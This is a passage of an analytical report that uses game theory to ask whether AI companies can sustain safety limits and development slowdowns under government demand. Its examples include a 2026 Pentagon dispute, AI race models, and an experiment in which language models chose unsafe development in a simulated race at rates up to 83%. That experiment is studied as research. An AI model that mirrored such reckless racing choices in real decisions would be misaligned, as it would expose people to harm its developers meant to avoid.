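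The two policies have opposite defaults when a company is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival lacks them. In Anthropic's second situation, the commitment begins only once there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful, so the company is not bound if the evidence is weak or even one competitor is careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its situations applies.

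Both clauses are mild deterrents. OpenAI's conditions sensibly rule out any response that would meaningfully increase the danger, but this leaves a defector with little to fear. The clauses also concern protection against catastrophic misuse and against models that act contrary to their developers' wishes, so they don't cover how to respond when a rival accepts a military customer's terms.

### When cheating shows only through noise

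Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a cartel whose members can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces or when demand is weak. In equilibrium, the firms hold back output until the price drops below a set level, then compete freely for a fixed number of periods, then cooperate again. No firm ever cheats, so every price war starts because demand was weak, and the firms know this. They fight anyway, because members would cheat if low prices didn't trigger price wars.

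The same reasoning can be put in terms of the payoffs used so far. Let δ be 0.9. Suppose that evidence of a breach turns up by mistake in 5% of the rounds in which both firms keep the limit, and with probability y in a round in which one of them breaks it. Joint restraint ends for good either way, leaving each firm with a discounted sum of 10. The value V of the agreement is then given by:

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10)

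This makes V about 23.8, compared with 30 if there were no false alarms. A firm that defects gains 2 at once and raises the chance of collapse from 5% to y. Restraint pays if:

0.9 × (y − 0.05) × (23.8 − 10) ≥ 2

The agreement therefore survives only if the chance of detection is at least 21%, or 53% with a prize of 4. If a defector gets the prize and continuing business of 1 per round, even certain detection isn't enough, although the agreement would survive the same offer if there were no false alarms. Shorter punishments, like those in Green and Porter's cartel, reduce the losses from false alarms but also deter cheating less.

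Classified contracts make rivals more likely to miss a real defection and to believe in one that didn't happen. Rivals who can't read a contract are less likely to find out that a firm has dropped a red line. A firm that has kept its red line may be unable to publish the clause that would prove it, so false rumours last longer. Even rivals who know the wording may be unable to tell whether a limit on surveillance holds, because that depends on what analysts do with the model, which people with security clearances can't disclose to competitors.

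Governments have good reasons to keep military operations secret, apart from any wish to break up agreements between suppliers. Secrecy doesn't always help a buyer that does want to break one up, because news of the first concession makes the remaining firms less confident in one another. Such a buyer would probably announce that a firm had signed but keep the details of the terms secret. Rivals would then know that something had changed but not whether it deserved punishment.

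### A race in which a disaster would ruin both firms

Limits on pace are also hard to monitor, because rivals can't see how far a firm's unreleased models have advanced. Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. In this model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. But each team decides only once how much safety to give up for speed, so none can respond later to a rival's recklessness.

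In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow such responses and reach the opposite conclusion about openness. They wrote amid the September 2026 calls for a slowdown and asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help.

In their model, each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. As long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment with a hazard rate λ, which may increase with the distance. The disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a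 rival with capability A₂ earn the firm a profit of:

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profit at rate r.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. If they pace, meaning that they advance together at speed g, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) with no risk. If they race, profits grow faster but may end at any moment. Per unit of current profit, the two paths are worth:

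Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more to both when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). This is the lower of two cutoffs in the paper's main theorem, which divides the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard | With g = 1/2, α = 2, β = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, permanent pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both are equilibria |
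| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, constant racing is not |

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold. If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

The cutoffs differ because a firm gains more from speeding up alone than from speeding up alongside its rival. Switching from pace to race adds 1 − g to a firm's speed, which raises its profit growth by (1 − g)α if it switches alone but only (1 − g)(α − β) if both firms switch. In the middle region, the danger outweighs the joint gain but not the individual one. Both firms would rather pace together than race together, but neither wants to slow down for a rival that always races. Fudenberg and Koh give an example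 in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing until a rival that always races catches up. Slowing is worth 0.3396 per unit of the firm's initial profit, while racing at once is worth 0.3448. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival always races.

So the middle region has the same problem of confidence as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The firms' starting point also matters. If safety has fallen far enough behind, the leader would lose more than it gained by waiting for it to catch up, so it races on. Faster safety progress and higher risk both favour pacing, and so does patience when the hazard rises with distance.

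In the low-risk region, pacing would make both firms poorer, so they face no dilemma. But the model includes only their profits, and a disaster would also harm people who own no shares in either firm. A risk too small to make the firms slow down could therefore still be much too large for everyone else.

The firms can also use strategies that depend on the whole history, such as grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent joint pacing can last if and only if each firm prefers it to joint racing at every level of capability the firms would reach. Grim trigger, with permanent racing as the punishment, is then enough to sustain pacing. The threat is credible because permanent racing is itself an equilibrium, and since no equilibrium gives either firm less, a more elaborate punishment would work no better. However, cooperation need not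 mean safety, because for some values in the middle region the firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

Renegotiation is also less of a problem than in the simple game. With a constant hazard of 0.9, r = 3 and the other values in the table, two firms that have just begun to race would both gain by stopping and letting safety catch up. But by the paper's formulas, once they have raced side by side for about 0.12 units of time, the wait would be so long and dangerous that both prefer to keep racing, so an offer to forgive has to come before then.

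All this assumes that each firm sees the other's capability at once. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a model becomes visible, and begins to earn money and create risk, only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that secretly starts to race now has L units of time before its rival can respond, and by then it has built a lead of L(1 − g) that it never loses. Below the lower cutoff pacing fails whatever the lag, and at or above the upper one it can survive any lag. In between, it lasts only if L is short enough. At a constant hazard, cheating is worth:

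B(L) = (1 − e^(−cL)) / c + e^(−cL) / (r − α + β + λ), where c = r − α + βg + λ

With the values just used, pacing is worth 0.4, and B(L) reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.61. L's units have no fixed length in months, so 0.61 is useful only for comparing cases. Embedded evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to this openness.

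### Adding a buyer to the race

Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include a government, and the extension below is this report's own. A buyer that pays for more capable models raises α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its capability. The hazard stays at 0.9, the safety speed at 1/2 and r at 3.

| Buyer's demand | α | β | Cutoffs | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
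| None | 2 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 1 and 1.5 | None |
| Strong, but goes to whoever leads | 3 | 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.19 |

Without the buyer, a hazard of 0.9 lies in the middle region, so pacing can last. When strong demand raises α to 3, the lower cutoff rises to 1 and permanent joint pacing fails, even if each firm sees everything the other does. Each firm then gets 0.526 from racing and 0.5 from pacing, so both are better off racing. At this hazard, pacing fails once α passes 2.8. Under moderate demand, pacing is still possible, but the firms would have to detect a secret acceleration about four times as quickly as they would without the buyer.

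The last row shows a buyer that shifts business from the laggard to the leader, which also raises β. The lower cutoff stays at 0.5 because two firms that speed up together gain no more than before. By contrast, demand that rewards both firms for advancing destroys pacing entirely, as continuing business did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fiercer rivalry does harm through secrecy, because it makes a hidden lead more valuable.

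A government might answer that it is buying something valuable and that the hazard is its own to judge. If the true hazard were 0.3, the firms would race without any encouragement, so the buyer would not have caused cooperation to fail. If it were 2, pacing would be an equilibrium in every row. The buyer's demand changes the outcome only when the hazard is somewhere between these values, and no one can measure it well enough to know whether it is.

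The model fits limits on pace but fits red lines poorly. A firm that agrees to let its AI guide weapons doesn't make the AI more capable by doing so, and the likely harm falls on people other than its competitors. Firms that share a red line therefore lack the common danger that sustains the pacing agreement in the model, so the prisoner's dilemma describes their position better.

### People and language models in a race

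Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited about 340 people online to race in pairs as imaginary technology companies. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. An unsafe player earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe player earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

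The winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of one was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Players who lost the race didn't face this risk. In a nine-round race, two players who were always safe would expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe would expect about 61, 27 or 7 in the three versions. When the maximum was 60% or 90%, both would do far better by staying safe, but one unsafe round against a rival that was always safe was enough to win all 100 points, with at most a 10% chance of a setback.

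The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand, made a significant difference to how often they played unsafe. The state of the race did predict unsafe play. For a player who was level with its rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. When both had last played safe, the odds were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead and about a third higher for each step behind. This second result is fragile because it only just reaches statistical significance in one version of the analysis and misses it in another. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their main hypotheses had failed.

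All the players saw their rival's last move perfectly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when detection is poor. It does suggest that people respond to defection even without a prior agreement to punish it. But an unsafe response was also the only way to catch up in this game, so we can't tell from the data whether players were punishing their rival or defending themselves. Each player's unsafe choices also endangered only that player, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model one firm's recklessness can ruin both.

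Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models. Although GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, the rival's previous move, which was the best predictor of what people did, helped little in predicting what the model did.

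Falling behind had no consistent effect either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84% and 87%. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as led by someone who liked risk, the order reversed, with 63% when it was leading or tied and 50% when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is mostly a selection effect, because a model that has played unsafe more often is more likely to be in the lead.

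It isn't clear that the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension thoroughly in a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Instructions mattered more than rank. Among the models tested with the full range of described attitudes to risk, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

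## Can reputation hold firms to their limits?

Rivals are bad at enforcing a safety limit because they often can't see a breach and usually hurt themselves by punishing it. But customers can cancel, engineers can work elsewhere and investors can back another company. If enough of them prefer a firm that will never give up its limits, firms benefit from appearing to be that kind. Game theorists define a player's reputation as the probability others assign to the player being a committed type, meaning one that sticks to a course of action whatever the consequences.

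### Why a firm that would give way might hold out

Even a small chance that a firm is committed to tit-for-tat can give an uncommitted firm a reason to restrain itself. Two firms that know which round is the last defect in every round, as the backward reasoning from the last round showed. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, changed one assumption. One firm thinks there is a small chance that the other can play only tit-for-tat, which means restraining at first and then copying the rival's last move. If the other firm is an ordinary one, it has a reason to play tit-for-tat too, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it is ordinary, and both would defect from then on.

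If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and there is a one-in-ten chance of the committed type, their proof guarantees that the ordinary firm keeps imitating that type while more than 62 rounds remain. They point out that this bound is loose, so cooperation may last much closer to the end. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour fairly well.

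The reasoning is simpler when the audience consists of customers who each decide once. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, uses a firm that chooses how much effort to put into its product and customers who choose whether to pay for the expensive version. The same payoffs can describe a firm with a red line and customers who pay extra if they trust it:

| | Customer trusts the firm | Customer doesn't |
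|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the limit** | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
| **Firm drops the limit** | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

The firm gets 1 more by dropping the limit than by keeping it, whatever the customer does. In a single round, it therefore drops the limit. The customer expects this and doesn't trust the firm, so each gets 1. A customer trusts the firm only if they think it is at least 50% likely to keep the limit.

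In the repeated version, each round has a new customer who knows the firm's record. At the start, customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed. An ordinary firm decides to keep the limit anyway. A customer withholds trust only if they think the firm is less than 50% likely to keep the limit. When the firm then keeps it, the probability that customers assign to its being committed at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. That probability rises from 1% to at least 2%, then 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. A seventh doubling would exceed 100%, so customers withhold trust in at most six rounds. In general, the number of such rounds is at most the logarithm of the starting probability divided by the logarithm of the confidence that customers require (Wolitzky, 2024, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, MIT lecture).

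In the worst case, the firm gets 0 in each of those rounds and 2 in every round afterward. With δ = 0.9, dropping the limit from the start and never earning any trust is worth 10.

| Starting chance that the firm is committed | Most rounds without trust | Least that holding out is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 14.6 |
| 1% | 6 | 10.6 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 7.7 |

In the last row, the guarantee is too small for the firm to hold out. A more patient firm would still hold out, since at δ = 0.95 the comparison is 25.2 against 20. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves in general that, as δ approaches 1, the firm's guaranteed payoff approaches what it would get if it could publicly bind itself to its best commitment. This holds for any starting probability above zero.

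A buyer can pay a firm enough to outweigh the value of its reputation. At δ = 0.9, a firm that customers already trust gets 20 by keeping the limit. If it drops the limit, it gets 3 now and 1 per round afterward, which is worth 12, so a one-time prize has to exceed 8 to make dropping the limit worthwhile. Steady payments are again more effective than a single award. Continuing business of 1 per round raises the value of dropping the limit to 21, which is more than 20 even without a prize. A holdout penalty of 1 per round also works because it lowers the value of keeping the limit to 10, less than the 12 from dropping it.

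Staff and investors fit this model less well than app users, because they commit themselves for years. Wolitzky explains that a long-lived observer may watch a firm behave well round after round and still suspect it will change once the observer relies on it. An engineer whose shares take four years to vest has this worry. The audience also has to care about the limit. A reputation for never conceding may attract some recruits, but it will put off a defence ministry that wants a supplier to accept its terms.

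### How unseen breaches wear a reputation down

In the models so far, customers see exactly what the firm does. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that an ordinary firm can't keep a reputation for commitment forever if customers see its actions only through noisy signals.

Suppose news about a firm is reassuring 90% of the time when it keeps its limit and 60% of the time when it quietly breaks it, and customers expect a firm that isn't committed to its limit to break it. If they are 50% sure that the firm is committed, one bad report lowers that to 20%. If they are 99% sure, the same report lowers it only to 96%, and they go on trusting the firm. The better a firm's reputation, the less a single breach hurts it, so a firm with an excellent reputation is tempted to allow small breaches. Over time the bad reports add up, and customers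 learn whether the firm is committed.

This result concerns the long run. Early on, noise makes it more valuable for a firm to be seen as possibly committed. With the same probabilities, Mailath's formula implies that a patient firm known to be ordinary earns at most 1.67 per round, while one that others think might be committed can still count on nearly 2.

A firm's reputation can last if outsiders see its conduct perfectly, because they would notice the first breach. This suggests that reputation protects a public refusal better than the terms of a signed contract. Everyone can see whether a company has accepted the all-lawful-uses clause, but not how analysts then use its model on a classified network. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that OpenAI said it controls its own safety software under the agreement and has staff with security clearances "in the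 loop", but those staff are bound by secrecy too.

Reputations can also last if doubt about the firm keeps returning. Wolitzky describes a model in which the firm's type has a small chance of changing each period, as it might under a new chief executive or new owners, so the firm always has a reason to prove itself. In another model he covers, observers remember only the recent past, and trust rises and falls in cycles. A firm with a clean record exploits that record, then slowly earns trust back. If app users forget a dispute within months, an AI company could go through such cycles too.

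### What a buyer gains by making an example

The state also has a reputation, for how it treats suppliers that refuse its terms. The economist Reinhard Selten studied a similar problem with a chain store that faces a new competitor in one town after another. Put a government in the store's place and let suppliers decide in turn whether to accept its terms:

| | Government gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|
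| Supplier accepts | 2 | 0 |
| Supplier refuses, government lets it | 0 | 0.5 |
| Supplier refuses, government punishes it | −1 | −0.5 |

Punishing a supplier always harms the government too, so it makes sense only as a warning to others. After the last supplier there is nobody left to warn, so the government would not punish that one. By the same backward reasoning as in the prisoner's dilemma, it never punishes anyone, and every supplier refuses. Selten called this a paradox because few people would expect a real chain store to give in every time.

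Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved it by adding a small chance that the punisher prefers to punish. With these payoffs and a one-in-ten chance, every supplier accepts until only three are left. Suppose ten remain and the first refuses. If a government that dislikes punishing gives way, it reveals that dislike and gets nothing from the other nine. If it punishes, it loses 1, but the next six accept, which is worth 12 to it. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance deters suppliers from refusing while more than ten remain.

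Reputation can matter even though the US government buys advanced AI from only a handful of companies. Kreps and Wilson found the same equilibrium when a single opponent faces the choice repeatedly, so each contract renewal counts as another occasion. But if the government gives the next occasion less than a third of the weight of the present one, it gives in at the first refusal. An administration about to leave office might discount the next occasion that heavily.

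There is some evidence that the Pentagon was thinking about other suppliers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* reports that defence officials believed Amodei's public statement was partly aimed at engineers in rival companies and could "poison the well" for later dealings with AI firms. Deterrence may not have been the only motive, though. Axios also called the designation arguably the best tool the department had for keeping Claude out of other contractors' military applications. A buyer also has an ordinary interest in being known for firm terms, because if it grants an exception to the first supplier who asks, many others will soon ask too.

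While deterrence works in this model, nobody refuses and the government never has to punish anyone. Kreps and Wilson's second version fits open conflict better. In that version, the supplier may also be a committed type, which prefers to refuse even if punishment is certain. Both sides may then hold out at a loss, each hoping that the other is bluffing, and a side that is bluffing eventually gives in.

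### What it may lose

Selten's game leaves out the possibility that a supplier avoids the government altogether. Suppose a contract is worth 1 to a supplier and there is a 10% chance of a serious quarrel later. Bidding still makes sense if the worst outcome is losing the contract, but if a quarrel would cost the supplier 10, the contract is worth nothing on average. Some firms would then ask for a higher price. Others would stay away, probably starting with those that have many other customers.

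Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Hegseth's broad reading of the designation sent a terrible message to any business considering government work, as Kahn reports. Axios notes that venture capitalists used to avoid most start-ups with deep government ties because they found politics and procurement too volatile. But OpenAI signed its deal within hours of the designation, so at least one large supplier was still willing to work with the government.

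An example probably frightens suppliers less if they think they can avoid the same treatment. The Pentagon could say that it applied one rule to everyone and any firm could stay safe by accepting it. Suppliers might reply that the government accepted Anthropic's restrictions in 2025, then punished the company for keeping them in 2026. Agreeing to the current terms offers limited protection if they can change after signing.

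### How customers reacted in February and March 2026

Most of the widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, which published them in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday, February 28, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. From then until March 3, daily removals averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday and doubled again on Sunday.

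The table shows other changes in the United States, each compared with the day before:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday, February 27 | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday, February 28 | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday, February 28 | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday, March 1 | −5% | +8% |

Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart for free iPhone apps that Saturday, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* also relied on Sensor Tower, so they don't add independent measurements.

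The percentages make the shift look larger than it was. ChatGPT's US daily users were only 2% below the previous week's level, though visits to its website were down 17%. Lee compares both with Monday, February 23, so part of each drop may just be the difference between a weekday and a weekend. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on March 2. Claude had already been climbing in Apple's US store before Anthropic's final refusal, from 124th on January 28 to a little over 20 places from the top by February 22. Lee suggests that a feature Anthropic had recently released, which imports a user's history from other chatbots, may have helped.

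ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Customers can therefore reward a small firm for holding out much more than they can punish a large one for conceding.

Sensor Tower's figures end on March 3, three days after the first jump in removals. They don't measure how many people later reinstalled ChatGPT or stopped using Claude, so how long the effect lasted is unknown.

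In response to the criticism, OpenAI's Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said he would amend the contract to state that OpenAI's systems would not be used for domestic surveillance of US citizens, as eWeek reports. He also called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision". The backlash may therefore have affected the terms of the deal more than OpenAI's business, although Altman had supported Anthropic's two limits before the backlash began.

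### Staff, investors and the money at stake

The evidence about staff is weaker. Kahn reports that many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two red lines. This shows sympathy, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so we can infer little from it about how many would have left or how many recruits either company gained or lost.

Anthropic's investors had a lot to lose. The company had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, by Axios' count, and its February funding round valued it at $380 billion. That valuation came before the designation, so it doesn't reflect investors' reaction to it. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

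The company still went ahead with plans to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus warned that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely include such warnings. The prospectus shows that the dispute still mattered to the company seven months later, but not how much harm it had done.

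The cancelled contract was small by comparison. It was worth $200 million, about 1% of the $18 billion or more in revenue that Kahn says was expected for 2026. Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue was at risk from Defense Department work alone. He estimated that losses across the whole business could reach "multiple billions", after allowing for how likely each customer was to read the designation broadly. A loss of $2 billion would be about 11% of the expected revenue. These figures were forecasts, not measured losses, and the company had a reason to stress the danger because it was asking a court for urgent relief.

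Claude's in-app subscription revenue in the United States rose 28% on February 27 and another 25% the next day, a 60% increase over two days, according to Lee's figures, which don't include dollar values. At an illustrative price of $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 830,000 extra subscribers for a year to replace the full $200 million, and about 8.3 million to replace $2 billion. The smaller number seems within reach for an app at the top of the charts, but the larger one would require a lasting change in the market, which can't be established from four days of data.

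The broad reading of the designation threatened Anthropic's investment and chip supply as well as its sales. Kahn notes that Amazon, Google and Nvidia all do business with the US military and might have had to give up their investments in Anthropic. Axios points out that Nvidia also sells Anthropic the chips it depends on. No number of new subscribers could have made up for losing those chips. The formal designation was much narrower, so the likely loss was closer to one that a good reputation could offset.

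## How many firms must refuse, and how can a buyer divide them?

A good reputation can make up for what a firm loses by keeping a red line, but it doesn't stop the buyer from going to another supplier. Whether a red line holds across the industry depends on how many firms keep it, and the calculations so far have included only two. In a larger group, a firm may also be tempted to leave the refusing to others, even if it wants the red line to survive. The buyer can also treat firms differently, offering one a generous contract and threatening another.

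### How large a coalition can last?

Cartels face the same difficulty. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and hold back output to keep the price up. The other firms sell as much as they like at that price, so each of them always earns more than a cartel member. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote that the promoter of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from other firms.

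A cartel can still last, because a member that leaves lowers the price for everyone, including itself. d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, given this fall in price, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A stable cartel meets both conditions, and at least one exists whenever the number of firms is finite. It can be found by starting with a cartel of one and adding firms as long as an outsider would gain by joining. When this stops, no outsider wants to join, and no member wants to leave because the last firm to join was at least as well off inside. The resulting cartel can be small, though. In one of their examples, the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

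Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied this reasoning to treaties, which also have to hold without a court that can compel members to stay. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through his model for ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Members of the treaty make the cuts that are best for them jointly, while each outsider does what is best for itself:

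| Countries in the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country in a treaty of three would get 4,600 whether it stayed or left. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves only 12% of the possible gain. The remaining members punish a country that leaves by cutting pollution less, but among ten countries this punishment is mild.

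Barrett concludes that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. Repetition helps less than the folk theorems suggest, because countries can renegotiate after a breach. FAO reports calculations for a repeated version in which the largest group that could sustain full cooperation fell from 102 countries to 67 as the potential gains from cooperating more than doubled.

These results are less discouraging for AI firms than for governments negotiating over the climate, because only a few companies train the most capable models. A coalition of three out of four would cover most of the industry.

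### What the buyer's money does to a coalition

McEvoy's *Not It* uses a simpler version in which each player either contributes or doesn't. Suppose there are four AI firms. Each firm that shows restraint gives all four a benefit of 2, perhaps because an accident that would discredit them all becomes less likely. Restraint costs the firm 3 in lost business. No firm would show restraint alone, since it would get 2 − 3 = −1. If all four do, each gets 8 − 3 = 5.

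The members of a coalition restrain only if enough firms join for the members to gain from it. With two members, each gets 4 − 3 = 1 and each outsider gets 4. If one member left, the other would lose by restraining alone and would stop too, leaving both with 0, so neither wants to leave. A third firm would get 3 by joining, less than the 4 it already has, so the stable coalition has two members. In general, the stable coalition's size is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it gives each firm, rounded up to a whole number, which here is 3/2 rounded up to two.

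McEvoy's model has no buyer, but we can add one that pays 4 to every firm that drops the limit, however many do. This payment acts as both a prize and continuing business. Restraint now costs a firm 3 + 4 = 7, and 7/2 rounds up to four, so all four firms must take part. If the buyer pays 6, the cost is 9 and a coalition needs five members, which is impossible in an industry of four.

| Firms that restrain | Each of them gets | Outsider, no payment | Outsider, payment of 4 | Outsider, payment of 6 |
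|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | – | – | – |

Oddly, the buyer's payment of 4 makes the stable coalition larger. Without the payment, two of the four firms could leave while the other two kept cooperating. Once the buyer offers it, the coalition would collapse if any firm left, because the remaining three would get only 3 each by cooperating and 4 each by taking the buyer's money. But cooperation now raises each firm's payoff only from 4 to 5, whereas without the buyer it could have raised it from 0 to 5. Barrett (1999) found the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail with only three countries or hold with 200, but global cooperation lasts only when there is little to gain from it.

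The coalition of four also depends on every member being ready to drop the limit if another leaves. Suppose one firm would keep the limit whatever the others did. The other three would get 5 each by keeping it too, but 6 each by all selling to the buyer (4 in payment and 2 from the committed firm's restraint), so they would sell. An unconditional commitment protects a firm's reputation, as the previous section described, but here it removes the threat that kept the others from selling.

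As in the two-firm game, payments that continue after the agreement collapses do more damage than payments that end with it. If the buyer paid firms only while some rival was still restraining itself, a coalition of two would remain stable, because a member that left would end both the coalition and its own payment.

McEvoy tested the model with groups of ten students over 13 rounds. The students chose in real time whether to join a coalition, saw what the others had chosen, and paid their contribution only if enough people joined. A coalition formed in 96% of trials when it needed three members but in 62% when it needed six. In theory, people should hurry to opt out so that the others have to pay. Most of the first decisions were to opt out when six members were needed, but to join when three were needed. A coalition that needed four out of four people would fail if even one opted out.

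The way members set their terms also affects how many join. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested several sets of rules on groups of ten. One rule bound members to contribute whatever was best for the coalition, and few people joined, as the theory predicts. Another required less of members, which should have raised the stable size from three to six, but no more people joined. Coalitions were larger when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. AI firms might likewise do better to start with the limit that the most reluctant firm proposes, though it may be so weak that the buyer doesn't mind it.

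### When one willing supplier is enough

In these examples, each additional firm that shows restraint does some good. This fits limits on pace, since there is less danger if three firms slow down than if two do. But red lines often work only if every capable firm refuses. If the government wants a model for fully autonomous weapons and one capable firm will sell it, the refusal of the other three doesn't prevent the use.

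One advantage of requiring unanimous refusal is that no firm can leave the work to others, because each knows the limit fails without it. But the buyer has to win over only one firm. Suppose each of the four firms values joint refusal at 5. Together they value it at 20, but the buyer can end it by offering any one of them slightly more than 5. Adding more firms doesn't raise this price and may lower it, because the buyer can look for the firm that cares least. If one firm values joint refusal at only 1, the buyer needs to pay just over 1.

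The more firms there are, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse. If each firm is 90% likely to refuse, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is 66% with four firms and 35% with ten. The number of capable suppliers therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on the task. There may be three or four if the task requires the very best models, but there could be a dozen if last year's models are good enough.

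The state's objection is also strongest when every firm refuses, because an elected government then has no supplier left. Even without a dispute, a government has ordinary reasons to want more than one supplier, since a sole supplier can raise its price, fail or change its mind.

### Paying one firm so that the rest follow cheaply

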